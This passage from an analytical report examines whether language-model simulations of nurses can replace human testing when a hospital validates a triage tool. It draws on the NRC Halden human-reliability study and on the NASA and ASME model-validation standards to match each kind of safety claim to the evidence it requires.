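The claim that the tool and the nurse together will never send home a patient with a life-threatening condition covers every patient and every nurse, including combinations nobody has imagined. A simulation could support it only if it included unusual people and reproduced the errors that people share. In the simulations examined so far, the simulated people have mostly varied too little, and the errors they share have been those of a single model.

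This claim is also hard to support with human tests. Suppose that one nurse in 50 accepts whatever the tool recommends. A test with 14 nurses has a 75% chance of including no such nurse, and the hospital would need about 150 nurses for a 95% chance of including at least one. A simulation with a million patients would also miss this behavior if none of the simulated nurses showed it.

The hospital would do better to replace the claim with narrower ones. It could program its software to send every child with a fever and a stiff neck to a doctor, whatever the tool and nurse decide, and test that rule by fault injection. It could then estimate a rate for the remaining failures and monitor it after installation. At one failure in 10,000 patients, a department that sees 60,000 patients a year would average six failures a year.

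### Do simulated users give a safe bound?

Some developers might hope to avoid collecting human data with the following argument. Simulated users are more capable and cooperative than people, so a system that fails with them will certainly fail with people. The argument has two premises:

- On every task, the simulated user is at least as capable and cooperative as a real one.
- A more capable and cooperative user never makes the system more likely to fail.

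The argument requires simulated people to be more capable than real ones on every task, but most of the evidence concerns averages. On the hardest customer-service tasks in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded in nearly a third of conversations with Americans. Even allowing for how the researchers selected the tasks, a developer who took 0% as an upper limit on the agent's success rate would have been badly wrong. A simulated nurse is also less capable than a real one in some ways because it cannot see the patient.

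The premise about cooperation fails when the user's job is to check the system. A nurse who cooperates by following a wrong recommendation makes the error the hospital is worried about, while a colleague who distrusts computers may catch the mistake. Simulated users that are too agreeable can therefore make the system fail more often than real nurses would.

The reverse argument, that a system that works with simulated users will work with people, is even weaker. It would fail even if both premises were true, because a system can serve capable, cooperative users well and fail everyone else. A failure with a simulated user is still worth investigating as a possible path to failure. To get a real bound, the hospital can assume the worst behaviour directly, as in the calculation in which nurses accept every wrong recommendation.

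### Compared with what?

A defender of simulation could reply that the hospital has to decide somehow, and that the alternatives are imperfect too. Without simulated nurses, it would probably rely on an expert's estimate, perhaps made using an established method of human reliability analysis (HRA), which also depends on judgement.

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) tested how well such methods predict what real crews do. Fourteen licensed crews worked through emergencies in a nuclear research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, mostly using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. All the teams had the same information, and the people assessing the predictions finished reviewing the analyses before they saw the crews' results.

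The emergencies were a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Each had an ordinary version and a harder one with failed instruments. All 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator in the ordinary version of the burst tube, but seven did not in the harder version.

In the harder version of the water-supply emergency, crews had to start an emergency form of cooling once two of three water levels fell below 12%. Two of the three gauges had failed, so the displayed levels could never meet this condition. Seven of the ten crews with usable results did not start the cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Of the three that did, only one had recognised that the gauges were wrong.

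Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each action, the analysts' predictions typically differed about a hundredfold in the burst-tube emergencies and tenfold or slightly more in the others. Many of the predicted failure rates were too low for the hardest actions. One team of analysts put the chance of failure at 2.5% for an action at which every crew failed, because the team had assumed crews would correctly understand the situation once they were following the right procedure.

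The predictions were better at showing which actions were hard. Taken together, they correctly ranked the four hardest actions in the burst-tube emergencies, although individual methods often got the ranking wrong.

No method was consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic. NRC points out that regulators often assume a particular method gives cautious estimates and so can be used for screening. The safe-bound argument for simulated users relies on the same assumption, which the crews' results did not support.

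The methods shared other problems with language-model simulations. Most did not explicitly allow for differences between crews, although the real crews differed widely. They also handled dependence between errors poorly. The usual formulas raise the probability of a second error after a first. One team estimated a 31% chance that crews that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling would fail again, but all seven such crews started it before the reactor core was damaged. The situation had changed, and the crews had new information. Likewise, a second check in a hospital may work better if the nurse takes new vital signs instead of only rereading the first assessment.

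Simulated people should therefore not have to be perfect before a hospital uses them, because the alternative, analysts' estimates, may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But the analysts' methods have been tested blind against real crews, and the re-enactments of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did not test simulated people that way. The analysts' errors are also easier to trace, because reviewers could link the 2.5% estimate to a specific assumption, whereas it is much harder to find out why a language model accepted a recommendation.

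Real observations helped the analysts too. A team using the ATHEANA method predicted the burst-tube results poorly in most cases. Forester and colleagues report that after the team adjusted its analysis using what it had learned about the crews, its predictions for the other emergency were very close. This was only one team and one further emergency, but it suggests that a modest amount of human data can improve expert judgement, not just simulations. A fair comparison would enter simulated crews and human analysts in the same blind test.

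### What human tests miss

Tests on people have their own sources of error. The Halden crews worked without one of their usual operators and used screens unlike the controls at their home plant, although they practised on the screens beforehand. Fourteen crews is also a small sample. If none of them failed at an action, the NRC's 90% range for the probability of failure ran from 0.01% to 13%, so two predictions could differ a thousandfold and both be consistent with the result.

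A hospital's test of its own nurses would have further weaknesses. Nurses who volunteer may be more interested in AI or more confident than their colleagues. Participants may be careless because the patients are invented and mistakes harm nobody. They may also be unusually careful because they know they are in a test and may suspect that some of the advice is deliberately wrong. The hospital can't assume that these effects cancel out.

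The hospital can learn more by examining what nurses do after the tool is installed. Suppose the tool is wrong about 5% of patients and independent clinicians review 2,000 randomly chosen records. They would find about 100 wrong recommendations and see what the nurse entered each time while treating real patients on ordinary shifts. But the hospital gets this evidence only after exposing patients to the tool, so it would need to begin with a limited trial and other safeguards. The reviewers can also miss errors, especially if the record omits what the nurse saw.

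Human tests and simulations therefore both need checking against real work, but human tests at least include people who can misread a screen, forget a finding or click the wrong button.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

Engineers already have a way to decide how much evidence a simulation needs. V&V 40, a medical device standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), starts with the question the model should help answer and the role it will play in answering it. The required evidence then depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, notes that setting these requirements before running the simulation limits the scope of the work. Doing so also makes it harder for a team to lower its standards after seeing a result it likes.

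NASA (2024) sets out a similar approach in its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B. It rates a model's influence from negligible to controlling, where "controlling" means that the model is the only evidence. It rates consequences from negligible to catastrophic, which includes a death. The two ratings are combined in a grid. Projects in the red part are clear candidates for following the whole standard, managers have discretion over those in the yellow part, and those in the green part have no critical need to follow it. The hospital could rate its possible uses of simulated nurses as follows.

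| Use of simulated nurses | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only evidence that nurses catch the tool's errors | Controlling | Catastrophic | Red |
| Used alongside limited tests of the hospital's nurses and ample data from similar hospitals | Moderate | Catastrophic | Red |
| Minor addition to tests of the hospital's nurses | Minor | Catastrophic | Yellow |
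| Only basis for choosing which screen to test next | Controlling | Minor | Yellow |
| Only source of possible failures for a nurse to replay | Controlling | Negligible | Green |

The same simulation can be good enough for one purpose and far from good enough for another. If the board has no other evidence, calling a result "preliminary" does not change its rating.

NASA also rates how thoroughly a model has been validated, from 0 to 4. Level 2 requires the model's key results to match data from a similar enough system, level 3 requires them to match data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires them to match across the real system's full range of operation. A simulated nurse that merely seemed believable to experts would reach level 1 at best. It might reach level 2 if it matched the clinicians in an online experiment, and level 3 if it matched the hospital's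 own nurses in a realistic trial. Level 4 would require data from night shifts, crowded waiting rooms and rare conditions.

These standards come mainly from the modelling of physical systems, but a NASA handbook (2026) extends the approach to AI. An AI model that predicts how a real system will respond should generally be assessed in the same way as other models, but chatbots that only support the modelling work may need different criteria. A simulated nurse whose answers stand in for real nurses' decisions counts as a predictive model, even though it runs on the same software as a chatbot.

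The handbook calls for validation data that are independent of the training data, and for training data that cover abnormal as well as normal conditions. It also warns about training data that are "too clean" to prepare a model for messy real inputs. All three are difficult to check for commercial language models, because developers rarely publish their training data. The hospital can partly compensate by testing the simulation on its own unpublished cases, including badly written notes and incomplete records.

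Simulations can help choose what to test, but simulated people may be a less reliable guide than simulated physical systems. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) works through an example in which a model identifies the worst-case size of a tibial tray, part of a knee implant, for physical fatigue testing. A hospital could similarly use simulated nurses to find the most error-prone cases and give those to real nurses. But the mechanics of metal under load are well understood, while simulated people have often been poor at predicting which questions or medical scenarios people find hard. The hospital should therefore also give real nurses some randomly chosen cases.

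The following table sets out what each claim requires.

| Claim | Fidelity needed | Minimum human evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system withstands a stated error | None for the stated error; level fidelity for any later check by a person | None if the later checks are automatic; otherwise, how often people miss the same cases | One injected error that gets past every check |
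| A path to failure exists | None, provided that a person could take each step | One person who can repeat the steps on the real system | A necessary step that people cannot take or the system blocks |
| One design is safer than another | Effect fidelity for that change | A test of both designs with real users | A large enough human test that finds no difference or the opposite one |
| The error rate is below a figure | Level fidelity on the same task | Enough human trials to put the upper confidence limit below the figure, such as 12 or fewer errors in 200 for a limit of 10% | Human trials that put the lower confidence limit above the figure |
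| No unacceptable failure will occur | Level, effect and spread fidelity, with realistic dependence, for all people and conditions | More than any practical test can supply in advance | One such failure |
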